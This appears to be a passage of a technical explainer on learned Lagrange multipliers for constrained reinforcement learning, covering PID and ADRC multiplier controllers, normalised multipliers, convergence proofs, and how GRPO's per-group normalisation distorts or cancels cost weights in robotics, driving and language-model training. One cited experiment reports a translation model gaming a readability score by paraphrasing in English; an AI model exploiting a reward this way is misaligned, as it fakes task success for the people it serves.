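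| Batch | Time in lava | New lava multiplier | Time with low energy | New energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 1.4 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2% | 1.6 | 3% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 2.5% | 0.9 |

After the first batch, the lava multiplier rises by 20 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.8. The energy multiplier would fall by 0.04, but it is already at zero. The robot then starts taking detours, which use more energy, so the energy multiplier begins to rise. By the fourth batch, the robot's time in lava is only half the limit, yet the lava multiplier has hardly come down from its peak.

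### Why multipliers lag and overshoot

A multiplier that has never hit zero equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations, where costs below the limit count as negative violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pure integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error. Such a controller is slow to respond to a new violation and slow to relax after an old one.

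A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a cost starts at 45 and its limit is 25. Each policy update lowers the cost by twice the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1, or raises it by twice the amount by which the multiplier falls below 1. With η = 0.05, the multiplier reaches 1 at the first update, which is enough to hold the cost steady, but it keeps rising because the cost is still above 25. When the cost crosses the limit, at the sixth update, the multiplier is 4.2. The cost keeps falling, to about 5 at the tenth update. The multiplier then drops to zero, and the cost climbs back over the limit.

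A smaller step size doesn't fix this. With a quarter of the dual step size, the multiplier peaks at 2.8, but the cost stays above its limit until the fourteenth update. The model leaves out other sources of damping that are present in real training, as well as noise.

### Proportional and derivative terms

Engineers met the same problem in thermostats and autopilots long ago, and their usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied it to multipliers in 2020. If g_t is the violation J − d at update t, the multiplier becomes

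λ_t = max(0, K_P g_t + K_I Σ g + K_D (g_t − g_{t−1}))

The proportional term depends on the current violation and drops to zero when the violation ends. In the model above, adding this term with K_P = 0.2 to the same integral term raises the multiplier to 5 at the first update. By the fourth update, when the cost crosses the limit, the multiplier has fallen to about 2.4. The cost then reaches a minimum of 21.8, compared with 5 with the integral term alone.

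The derivative term responds to how the cost is changing. If the cost is above the limit but falling fast, the term lowers the multiplier early. If the cost is below the limit but rising, the term raises the multiplier before a violation occurs.

The proportional and derivative terms both make the multiplier more sensitive to noise. If the measured cost has a standard error of 5, noise moves the integral term in the example by about 0.25 per batch, while the proportional term varies by about 1, which is as large as the correct multiplier. The derivative term is noisier than the proportional term at the same gain, because the difference between two independent batches has a standard error of about 7.

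A large multiplier λ also makes the policy's updates large. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do the same. When λ is 4, the reward has a weight of 0.2 and the cost has a weight of 0.8.

Adding a proportional term can make the method work where the plain update fails. In the sine and cosine problem, where no fixed weight works, the plain update never settles on the solution. Ramirez and colleagues found that a controller with proportional and integral terms reached the solution at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, as long as the damping was strong enough.

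They note that this controller is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier term. With a limit of 0.5 and a penalty of (ρ/2)(sin x − 0.5)², the second derivative at the correct point is 0.75ρ − 1.155, so the point changes from a maximum to a local minimum once ρ exceeds about 1.54. A moderate ρ would not be enough with a quadratic penalty alone, but it is enough here because the accumulated term supplies the multiplier.

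### What ADRC adds

The controller of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, from January 2026, comes from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It has two additions. One is a moving target. At the start of training the cost is usually far above its limit, so a plain multiplier accumulates a large total before the policy has had time to respond. ADRC instead compares the cost with a target that starts at the current cost and declines smoothly to the limit. If the cost is steady at first, the target after t updates is

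r_t = d + (J_0 − d)(1 + ct) e^(−ct)

With a starting cost of 45, a limit of 25 and c = 0.1, the target is 39.7 after 10 updates and 25.8 after 50. The designer accepts violations early in training so that the cost approaches the limit more steadily.

The other addition is an observer, a running estimate of everything besides the multiplier that affects the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy. The controller adds this estimate to its correction. The paper's model of the cost gives the multiplier the wrong sign, so a larger penalty would raise the cost, but the final update rule works in the right direction. If the target is constant, that rule reduces to a PID controller whose three gains depend on three other numbers. In practice, then, the new parts are the moving target and a method for resetting one of those three numbers during training.

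The experiments combined plain, PID and ADRC multipliers with four standard learning algorithms. The table gives the violation rate during training on two simulated driving tasks.

| Algorithm and task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
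| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC has the lowest rate in every row, although two of the improvements on RacecarGoal are small and the PPO results on that task varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. Both additions, the moving target and the resetting of the observer's gain, seem to matter. In a separate set of PPO runs on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 33% for the full method, 65% without the moving target and 54% without the gain reset. Breaking the limit in a third of training is still too often for an agent to be trained on a real road.

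Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, are more critical of PID control. They write that it adds hyperparameters, has no theoretical guarantees and often does no better than the plain update. The results in the table above are somewhat more favorable to PID, which beat the plain update in seven of eight rows, mostly by modest margins.

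### Several multipliers and one policy

The algorithm updates each multiplier using only the corresponding cost, but all the multipliers affect the same policy. In the earlier softmax example, raising the first weight lowered cost 1 but raised cost 2. Correcting one violation can therefore create another, which the algorithm must then correct by adjusting a second multiplier, after a further delay.

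Redundant constraints make the total penalty more likely to overshoot. If the lava cost and its heat-damage duplicate have the same limit, both multipliers rise by η times the same violation. The total penalty on lava then grows twice as fast, as if the designer had doubled the dual step size. Unlike a fixed weighted sum, the algorithm can eventually correct the total.

The multipliers never settle if no policy can meet all the limits at once. In the earlier example of an agent that must spend 60% of its time in each of two places, the two shortfalls always add up to at least 20% of the time, so the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least 0.2η at every update. Ramirez and colleagues find this growth useful because a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can satisfy its constraint. A designer who watches the multipliers can stop the run and reconsider the limits.

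However, a multiplier that grows unchecked ruins training. In 2022, Roy and colleagues trained a robot for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and then for another 2.5 million under a feasible one. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's error diverged and the robot's performance collapsed. The same can happen with a feasible constraint if the agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy it.

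Their remedy is to pass the multipliers through a softmax. The algorithm adjusts a number z_k for each constraint, and the multiplier is

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a_0) + Σ_j exp(z_j))

where a_0 is a constant. The reward gets what is left, λ_0 = 1 − Σ λ_k, so all the weights add up to 1 and the updates can't grow without limit. In the experiment with the impossible constraint, the normalised version stayed stable.

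However, normalisation doesn't bound the ratio of a constraint's weight to the reward's. This ratio, λ_k/λ_0, equals exp(z_k − a_0), which can become so large that the reward has almost no influence. A multiplier can't reach zero either, so a constraint that the agent meets with room to spare keeps some weight. Roy and colleagues also keep every z_k at or above zero, so if a_0 is zero and there are five constraints, the reward's weight can never exceed one sixth.

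Their robot could learn the navigation task under any one of five constraints. With all five at once, it met every limit but didn't learn to reach the goal, because any change in its behaviour that might lead towards the goal would first have broken a limit.

To get it out, Roy and colleagues added a sixth constraint, which required the robot to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Failure at the task then raised a multiplier, just as time in lava did. The robot violated constraints for a period before it settled on a policy that met all the limits and reached the goal. An untrained robot rarely reaches the goal, but it also receives the main reward for progress towards it. The researchers therefore used the larger of λ_0 and the success multiplier as the weight on the main reward, which made learning much faster. If λ_0 has shrunk to 0.05 and the success multiplier is 0.4, for example, the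 main reward has a weight of 0.4.

The combined method also worked in a larger game world with four constraints, after up to 50 million steps. It needs a task with a clear definition of success, and the designer must also set a threshold for the success rate. If the threshold is 99% where only 80% is possible, the success multiplier will outweigh the safety constraints.

### What remains to tune

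Learned multipliers replace K weights with K thresholds, a dual step size, the initial multipliers and sometimes controller gains. They make tuning easier only if these settings are easier to choose than the weights.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that they are, because the dual step size affects how well training solves the problem, while a weight determines which problem it solves. They tested this on the small classifier described earlier, for which none of 20 fixed weights hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as dual step sizes, 15 hit it, from about 0.002 up to 100. The five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly. Using the multiplier added about 5% to the computation on this task and under 2% on the digit-recognition task.

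That is a wide range, but the test was easy because it had a single constraint, a small fixed data set and no agent whose behaviour changes the data. Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, that noisy estimates keep the multipliers from settling, and that the remedies add their own hyperparameters.

In reinforcement learning, the evidence is more mixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe PID control as highly sensitive to its gains, which rarely carry over from one task to another. They present their own method as robust because, in their comparison, every setting they tried beat the PID and plain multipliers. But a poor setting could still make training much less safe, though perhaps better than with the alternatives. With PPO on RacecarGoal, lowering one gain from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01 cut the violation rate from 70% to 33% and then to 20%,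 and raising the speed of the moving target from 0.05 to 0.25 nearly doubled it, from 34% to 63%.

A suitable dual step size also depends on the cost's units, which matters more with several costs. If a designer records a cost in centimetres instead of metres, the violation becomes 100 times as large, so its multiplier rises 100 times as fast. The multiplier then applies to a cost that is 100 times as large, so the penalty grows 10,000 times as fast, although the limit describes the same behaviour. A single dual step size is reasonable for several costs only if they are on similar scales, for instance after the designer divides each cost by its threshold.

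The multipliers' initial values matter less. Ramirez and colleagues recommend zero, since any other value is a hand-picked weight, but they add that training can correct a bad starting value, which it can't do for a bad fixed weight. With a poor starting value, the agent may still do something destructive before its multipliers have risen.

### Learning the dual step size

An algorithm can also adjust the dual step size. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduces MetaL, a method for limits that a designer may have set too tightly. At each update, MetaL changes the multiplier, trains the critic with it, and measures the critic's error on data held back from that update. It then calculates how a slightly different step size would have changed this error and adjusts the step size to reduce it.

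The experiments compared MetaL with a plain learned multiplier and four fixed weights on four simulated control tasks. They covered a range of limits, including some that no agent could meet while doing the task. In the table, the overshoot is how far the average violation exceeded its limit, and the score is the return minus 1,000 times the overshoot.

| Method | Return | Overshoot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
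| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed weight 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |
| Plain learned multiplier | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

Two of the fixed weights scored higher than the plain learned multiplier. This is less damaging to the learned multiplier than it looks, because the average includes tasks whose limits are impossible to meet. On those tasks, the plain multiplier keeps rising and the return collapses. On one of these tasks, MetaL instead shrank its step size towards zero, so the multiplier became almost constant and the agent learned to do the task as well as it could at that penalty.

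MetaL therefore turns a hard limit into a soft preference when the limit seems unachievable. That suits limits on energy use but not limits on collisions. Roy and colleagues present their success constraint as a way to make progress without softening the other constraints. The scoring rule also favours MetaL's compromise, and the plain multiplier would score higher than MetaL if each unit of overshoot counted about four times as much. The best fixed weight differed between tasks, and a weight of 0.1 did well on average but failed completely on a humanoid walking task whose limit was achievable.

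### Tasks built only from constraints

Ishihara and colleagues trained a six-legged robot to stand up with the reward set to zero. They described the whole task through constraints, 12 of them on the final positions of its hips and knees and the others on falling, hitting the floor, swinging its legs and tilting. The policy then maximises only the sum of the constraint terms, each scaled by its multiplier, so the multipliers act as reward weights.

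The limits can apply to a single moment or to the whole episode. A reward for standing up usually penalises a wrong pose at every step, but the robot may need to pass through many odd poses on the way. Ishihara and colleagues constrained the pose only at the last step.

Each added constraint mostly had its intended effect. Adding the limit on leg swing cut the fastest joint movement from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second, and adding the limit on tilt cut the final tilt from about 4 degrees to less than 0.1. The score for the final pose fell from 0.925 with two kinds of constraint to 0.896 with all five. Using the policy without further training, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses.

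The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. One of the other Lagrangian methods failed to learn the task, and another reached a similar result more slowly. Ishihara and colleagues attribute their faster learning to a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future totals, which seems to work better when changing multipliers keep shifting those totals.

Several of their limits require that an event never happen. The measured rate can't be below zero, so the multipliers for these limits can never fall. They still have a ceiling in effect, because the algorithm updated them only every 5,000 iterations in a run of a million, using the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.1. That allows about 200 steps, which can raise a multiplier to about 20 at most. The update interval and step size therefore determine how strictly training can enforce a rule, even though neither appears in the task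 description.

Ishihara and colleagues accept that constraints alone are awkward for goals with no natural threshold, such as walking as fast as possible. They suggest combining constraints with a reward for such tasks.

### Weights that follow the distance to the limit

A different robotics method, by Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, avoids the lag by not accumulating anything. It sets the weights afresh at every time step from how close each penalty is to its limit. If p_i is a cautious estimate of penalty i, about three standard deviations above its recent average, and τ_i is the limit, the rule is

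Δ = min(1, Σ (p_i/τ_i)²)

The reward has a weight of 1 − Δ, and the penalties share Δ in proportion to their terms in the sum. Suppose the robot may tilt by 0.2 radians in either direction, and the estimates are 0.1 sideways and 0.04 forward. The two terms are 0.25 and 0.04, so Δ is 0.29 and the reward's weight is 0.71. As soon as the sideways estimate reaches 0.2, the reward's weight is zero.

In simulation, the robot walked twice as fast with this method as with the best fixed penalty. A standard learned multiplier let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees, when the limit was about 10. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong suggest that one reason is delay, since a multiplier needs several updates to grow from near zero. They then trained a real 60-kilogram robot from scratch, and it completed five trials of almost an hour each without falling.

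The drawback is that the robot can't use its full allowance, because the reward has no weight at the limit. This hardly matters for tilt, since a good gait is fairly level anyway, but it matters more for a quantity such as motor torque, which a walking robot has to use. The method's theoretical guarantees assume that the best solution has penalties near zero and that neither the robot's movement nor its learning changes abruptly. A simulated hopping robot that violated these assumptions still travelled 20% further and used 57% less torque than with the default reward, but the method couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't fall.

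### Proofs about the final policy

When a multiplier oscillates, the policies can satisfy a limit on average over training even if no single policy satisfies it. In the three-action example, the algorithm might cycle between agents that always pick x, always pick y and always pick z, spending 30%, 20% and 50% of the updates on them respectively. The averages over the run would be exactly right, but the final policy would be whichever one training stopped at, and only the agent that always picks z meets both limits.

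Last-iterate convergence, a stronger kind of result, concerns the policy at the end of training. Montenegro and colleagues report that earlier proofs of this kind, from 2022 to 2024, had bounds that grew with the number of states and actions, covered only softmax policies, or allowed only one constraint. Their 2025 proof covers several constraints and continuous states and actions.

They obtain it from the extra term that limits the multipliers' size, (ω/2) Σ λ_k². This term changes the multiplier update to

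λ_k ← max(0, (1 − ηω)λ_k + η(J_k − d_k))

The factor 1 − ηω gradually reduces the influence of old violations on the multiplier, which damps the oscillation. With η = 20 and ω = 0.0005, the multiplier loses 1% of its value at each update. But the policy has to stay slightly above its limit, as it does under a quadratic penalty with ρ = 1/ω, because only a continuing violation can offset this decay. Lu and colleagues' entropy bonus serves a similar purpose but acts on the policy.

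The proof assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that only nearly optimal policies have a nearly zero gradient. This is usually impossible to verify for a large neural network. Under further conditions, Montenegro and colleagues extend the result to deterministic policies, where the agent explores with random noise during training and the designer switches the noise off afterwards. An earlier 2025 method by Rozada and others also reaches the best deterministic policy, but it handles only one constraint. Its bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε^18 for an error of ε, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 262,000.

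A single multiplier is too blunt for limits that must hold in every state, because it applies the same penalty on an empty road as in front of a pedestrian. In May 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues used a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. Training such a network by the ordinary rule is especially unstable, since correcting the multiplier for one state also changes it for similar states. They instead calculate the multiplier each state should have, train the network to predict it, and add a quadratic penalty to damp the policy's swings.

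The theoretical version of the algorithm finds the best policy for the current multipliers before it changes them again. There is a proof that its multipliers converge, and that any policy the sequence of policies keeps coming arbitrarily close to is feasible and optimal. A practical algorithm takes only a few gradient steps between changes to the multipliers, so a designer still has to test the final policy against every limit on fresh episodes.

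## When normalisation changes the weights

A learned multiplier helps only if it changes the policy update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for fine-tuning language models, rescales the scores before every update, which can weaken or cancel the multiplier.

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a language model on mathematics problems, and other researchers have since used it for driving and robotics. It needs no critic, which for a large language model is often a second large model. Instead, GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt:

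1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt, for example 8 or 16.
2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Use the result as the advantage of the whole answer, so that answers above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. (The small-group examples here use the standard deviation that divides by n − 1.) Scores of 100, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. This is convenient with a single reward, since nobody has to choose its units, but it interferes with the weights when there are a reward and several costs.

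### Effective weights

The obvious way to include costs is to compute a penalised score for each answer, S = λ_R R − Σ λ_k C_k, and then standardise S. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out what summing first does to the weights. Let σ_R, σ_k and σ_S be the standard deviations of the reward, cost k and the penalised score within the group. Let Z_R and Z_k be the reward and cost k after separate standardisation. The reward minus its mean equals σ_R Z_R, and the same holds for each cost, so the advantage is

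A = (λ_R σ_R / σ_S) Z_R − Σ (λ_k σ_k / σ_S) Z_k

Normalisation turns the nominal weight λ_k into an effective weight λ_k σ_k / σ_S, which depends on how much each signal varies under the current policy.

Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 1, and a cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. At a violation rate p, the cost has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.196 at 4% and 0.099 at 1%. If the two signals are uncorrelated, σ_S² is the sum of their squared weighted standard deviations. The effective weights are then as follows.

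| Violation rate | Nominal cost weight | Effective reward weight | Effective cost weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 4% | 10 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

With equal nominal weights, the penalty has about 39% of the reward's influence at a violation rate of 4%, and 20% at a rate of 1%. The squares of the two effective weights always add up to 1, so neither can exceed 1. At the 4% rate, raising the cost's nominal weight tenfold therefore raises its effective weight only 2.7 times. Most of the change in the ratio between the two comes from the reward's effective weight, which falls to about a quarter of its earlier value.

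This is less alarming because, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*, all the terms share the denominator σ_S. Dividing by σ_S changes the length of a group's update but not the ratio between the raw weights, so for one prompt the update still points in the direction set by the penalised reward. The distortion appears when the algorithm adds up groups with different values of σ_S. Girgis and colleagues warn that changing one multiplier alters the balance between the reward and the other constraints. This is true of a batch of different prompts but not of a single group.

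### How a multiplier cancels

A weight has no effect if only one signal varies within a group. Suppose the robot makes eight attempts, never reaches the goal, and steps in lava once. With a lava weight of 0.01, the penalised scores are −0.01 and seven zeros. The attempt with lava gets an advantage of −2.47, the same as with a weight of 1 or 100.

Girgis and colleagues saw something similar in a 10 × 10 grid world with lava, a battery and a reward only for reaching the goal. When they summed the signals before normalising, the smallest non-zero lava weight they tried, 0.01, cut the time in lava to nearly the minimum. The formula suggests this happens because the reward doesn't vary in groups where every attempt reaches the goal or none does, so the lava cost gets a full-sized advantage. With learned multipliers and limits of 1% on both costs, summing first drove both costs close to zero early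 in training, even though the multipliers stayed small. Normalising each signal before summing let the costs rise towards their limits, and results varied less across the five seeds.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same cancellation when language-model agents receive a small extra reward. Varying the coefficient on this reward over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

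The multiplier also cancels when the reward and the cost measure the same thing. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a model that reads text and images to decline harmful requests. A separate scoring model estimated the probability p that an answer gave harmful help. On harmful prompts the reward was 1 − p and the cost was p, so the penalised score was 1 − (1 + λ)p. Its standard deviation also contains the factor 1 + λ, and the division removes it. In the experiment, the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the model safer. The model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% when Han trained it with no limit at all. (The cost in that run was a corrected version of p, so the cancellation was only approximate.)

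### Normalising before summing

The remedy is to standardise each signal within the group before adding them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *MO-GRPO* for training on several rewards. They proved that when uncorrelated rewards are summed before standardisation, the correlation between reward i and the advantage in large groups is σ_i / σ_S, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i and σ_S is that of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. When the rewards are standardised separately, each of K uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or about 0.71 for two.

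One test was translation from English into Japanese, with separate scores for accuracy and readability. The readability score varied more. Summing the scores before standardising them raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model paraphrased the sentence in simple English instead of translating it, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. When each score was standardised separately, it preferred them 69% of the time, and both scores rose slightly.

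GRPO's division doesn't cause this problem. Dividing the total by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with anything, so the theorem also applies without the division. Ichihara and colleagues also tested a version that only subtracts the mean, and the Llama model still lost accuracy. Separate standardisation helps here by correcting the unequal size of the signals, which affects any weighted sum.

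*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason not to sum rewards before standardising them. For example, two answers might be scored on two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. GDPO standardises each reward separately before summing, so the advantages in the second case become −1.41 and 1.41. It then standardises again over the whole batch, so that using more rewards doesn't make the advantages larger.

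In another example from Liu and colleagues, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so every total is 1. Summing the rewards before standardising them gives every answer an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO also gives zero, although Liu and colleagues claim it doesn't. The second reward is always 1 minus the first in this group, so the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

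Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend the argument to graded scores for image captions. They prove that, with the other answers held fixed, summing the scores before normalising makes an answer's advantage depend only on its total. If the weights express what the designer wants, two answers with the same total are equally good, and the algorithm should give them the same advantage.

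The case for GDPO therefore depends on how well it trains models. Liu and colleagues report better results with GDPO than with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they trained four sizes of a programming model on seven rewards. Average pass rates across four benchmarks were almost the same for both methods at the three smaller sizes. At the largest size, the average was 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO.

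Standardising each reward separately also doesn't guarantee that the weights work as intended. Liu and colleagues found that if one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often learns mainly to earn the easy one, even when its weight is small. They suggest giving the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a set score.

### Adding limits

As *Faithful GRPO* (2026) notes, separate standardisation with fixed weights still doesn't enforce a threshold. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise separately but use learned multipliers, kept in proportion by the softmax described earlier. Their advantage is

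A = λ_R Z_R − Σ λ_k Z_k

and the effective weights are now the multipliers themselves. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same form to models that control robots from images and instructions.

The multiplier update has to use the raw costs, because a standardised cost averages zero in every group and so can't show whether a limit holds. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that receive standing instructions from an operator, called a system prompt, and then a user request that may conflict with them. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for obeying the system prompt and, separately, for helping the user. The policy update adds the standardised helpfulness score to λ times the standardised obedience score, while the multiplier update uses the average raw obedience score. Chen and colleagues report that both obedience and helpfulness improved across five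 models.

The raw average also has to be accurate. Han's scoring model ranked answers well but put the average probability of refusing a harmless request at 18%, when the labelled rate was 2%. Because the estimate was above the 10% limit, the multiplier on refusals kept rising, and the resulting pressure against refusing made the limit on harm harder to meet. With separate standardisation, 7.6% of test prompts produced harmful answers. This fell to 4.8% after Han corrected the averages using a few hundred labelled answers.

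### Driving and mathematics tests

Girgis and colleagues tested their method on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark in which a model plans the next four seconds of a car's path. Stage 1 of the benchmark uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic scenes that start with the car slightly off course. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives the wrong way or breaks a traffic-light rule. Otherwise the score, between 0 and 1, reflects progress, comfort and similar qualities. The runs with learned multipliers required 99% compliance with each of the first three rules.

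| Method | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | In drivable area, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Equal fixed weights, sum first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 62.5% | 0.968 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalise first | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Tuned fixed weights, sum first | 0.463 | 0.350 | 64.3% | 0.967 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalise first | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
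| Learned multipliers, sum first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Learned multipliers, normalise first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% | 0.721 |

All four runs with fixed weights made the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. The car made more progress but left the drivable area more often. Switching from equal fixed weights to learned multipliers raised the stage 1 score by almost 0.3, while normalising first added only 0.03 to 0.16. The comparison includes only two sets of fixed weights, and a better set might have closed some of the gap. The table has a single value for each method, so it is hard to tell whether the difference between 0.743 and 0.774 would hold with other seeds.

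The training curves support normalising first more strongly. When Girgis and colleagues summed first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1 and the weight on the reward fell close to zero. Compliance still stayed below 99%, and progress kept improving for much of training. The cancellation described above could explain this. In a group where all 16 planned paths stay on the road and break no other rule, only the reward varies, so normalising gives it a full-sized advantage however small its weight. When they normalised first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. Later the collision rate worsened, and the collision multiplier rose in response.

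PPO-Lagrangian, which combines learned multipliers with critics, did better in stage 2. In stage 1 it also avoided at-fault collisions in more scenes (98.6%, compared with 95.7% for normalising first), but its car made less progress. It needed a separate 3-billion-parameter model as the critic.

The mathematics test used school-level word problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the limits required a minimum share of correct answers as well as the right format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three model sizes, given in billions of parameters.

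| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required share | 75 | 90 | 95 |
| GDPO | 62.9 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| Learned multipliers, sum first | 64.0 | 75.1 | 73.1 |
| Learned multipliers, normalise first | 71.2 | 80.2 | 88.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4 | 64.2 | 89.1 |

At 7B, summing before normalising shortened answers to about 120 tokens and made them less accurate, while normalising first kept them at 257 tokens. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate at this size, with answers of 328 tokens. The smaller models did much better with normalising first than with PPO-Lagrangian. No method reached the required share on the test problems. Girgis and colleagues say that the limits held on the training problems and describe the shift from training to test as small, but the 3B model missed its target by almost 10 percentage points.

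### What separate standardisation loses

Dividing a cost by its own standard deviation removes its size. Suppose the cost is the speed of impact, and one drive in a group of four ends in a collision. The advantages are 1.5 for that drive and −0.5 for the others, whether the collision happens at 1 km/h or 60 km/h. Costs of 0 or 1 avoid this, which is one reason to use them here.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. If a scoring model rates 16 harmless answers between 0.010 and 0.013, the differences are meaningless, but standardisation scales them up to a standard deviation of 1. Normalising first is worse here than summing first. With a reward standard deviation of 0.5, a cost standard deviation of 0.001 and equal weights, summing first gives the cost an effective weight of 0.002, while normalising first gives it a weight of 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result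 for GRPO with one reward: the minimum error of a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward on that prompt. Programs usually add a small constant to the denominator, but a typical value of 0.000001 is far too small to help here.

Rare violations get extra weight too. If one answer in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardised cost is 3.75, four times what it would be without dividing by the standard deviation. If eight break it, the division only about doubles each one's cost. A single accidental violation can therefore cause a large update.

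Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, had a similar problem when they trained a model to talk to simulated dementia patients. Most of their scores were tied at zero, and one different score would push all the tied dialogues below average. They replaced each score with its rank in the group, rescaled to between −1 and 1. This limits the effect but doesn't remove it. If seven dialogues out of eight tie and the eighth does better, standardisation gives each tied dialogue −0.35 and the eighth 2.47, while ranks give −0.14 and 1, so the better dialogue still counts seven times as much as each of the others.

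Song and colleagues keep safety out of the sum. If a dialogue breaks a safety rule, they replace its other advantages with a fixed negative advantage. They say that a violating dialogue then always ranks below a safe one in the same group. Because their five other scores each range from −1 to 1, this is guaranteed only if the fixed penalty is larger than 5.

If no answer in a group breaks a rule, all the answers have the same cost, so the cost contributes nothing to that group's update. At a violation rate of 1%, this happens in 85% of groups of 16. The cost also contributes nothing if every answer breaks the rule, so the prompts the policy handles worst produce no correction, although they still raise the multiplier. Summing first has the same weakness, because it also compares answers only within a group. Han dealt with this by choosing prompts in advance. Only 130 of 598 harmful prompts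 drew both harmful and harmless answers from the untrained model in four tries, and Han trained on 120 of those.

Normalising first also changes the objective, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the policy breaks a rule with probability p on a given prompt. The original Lagrangian uses the gradient of p, but standardisation in a large group divides that gradient by √(p(1 − p)). This gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, which is more sensitive to changes in the violation rate near 0 and 1. Cutting violations on one prompt from 1% to zero lowers 2 arcsin √p by 0.20. Cutting them on another prompt from 50% to 41% lowers it by only 0.18, although that prevents nine times as many violations.

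The multiplier still responds to the raw violation rate, so if it settles at a positive value, the limit holds on average. But the policy may be worse than the best one that meets the limits, because training weighted the reward against the costs differently on different prompts.

### Leaving out the division

A simpler fix is to subtract the group mean without dividing. The multipliers then keep their full effect and the update follows the original Lagrangian, but the designer has to deal with differences in scale again.

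Han compared the two approaches over three seeds, using the corrected averages. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced harmful answers.

| Method | No limit | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise first | 8.9 | 4.8 |
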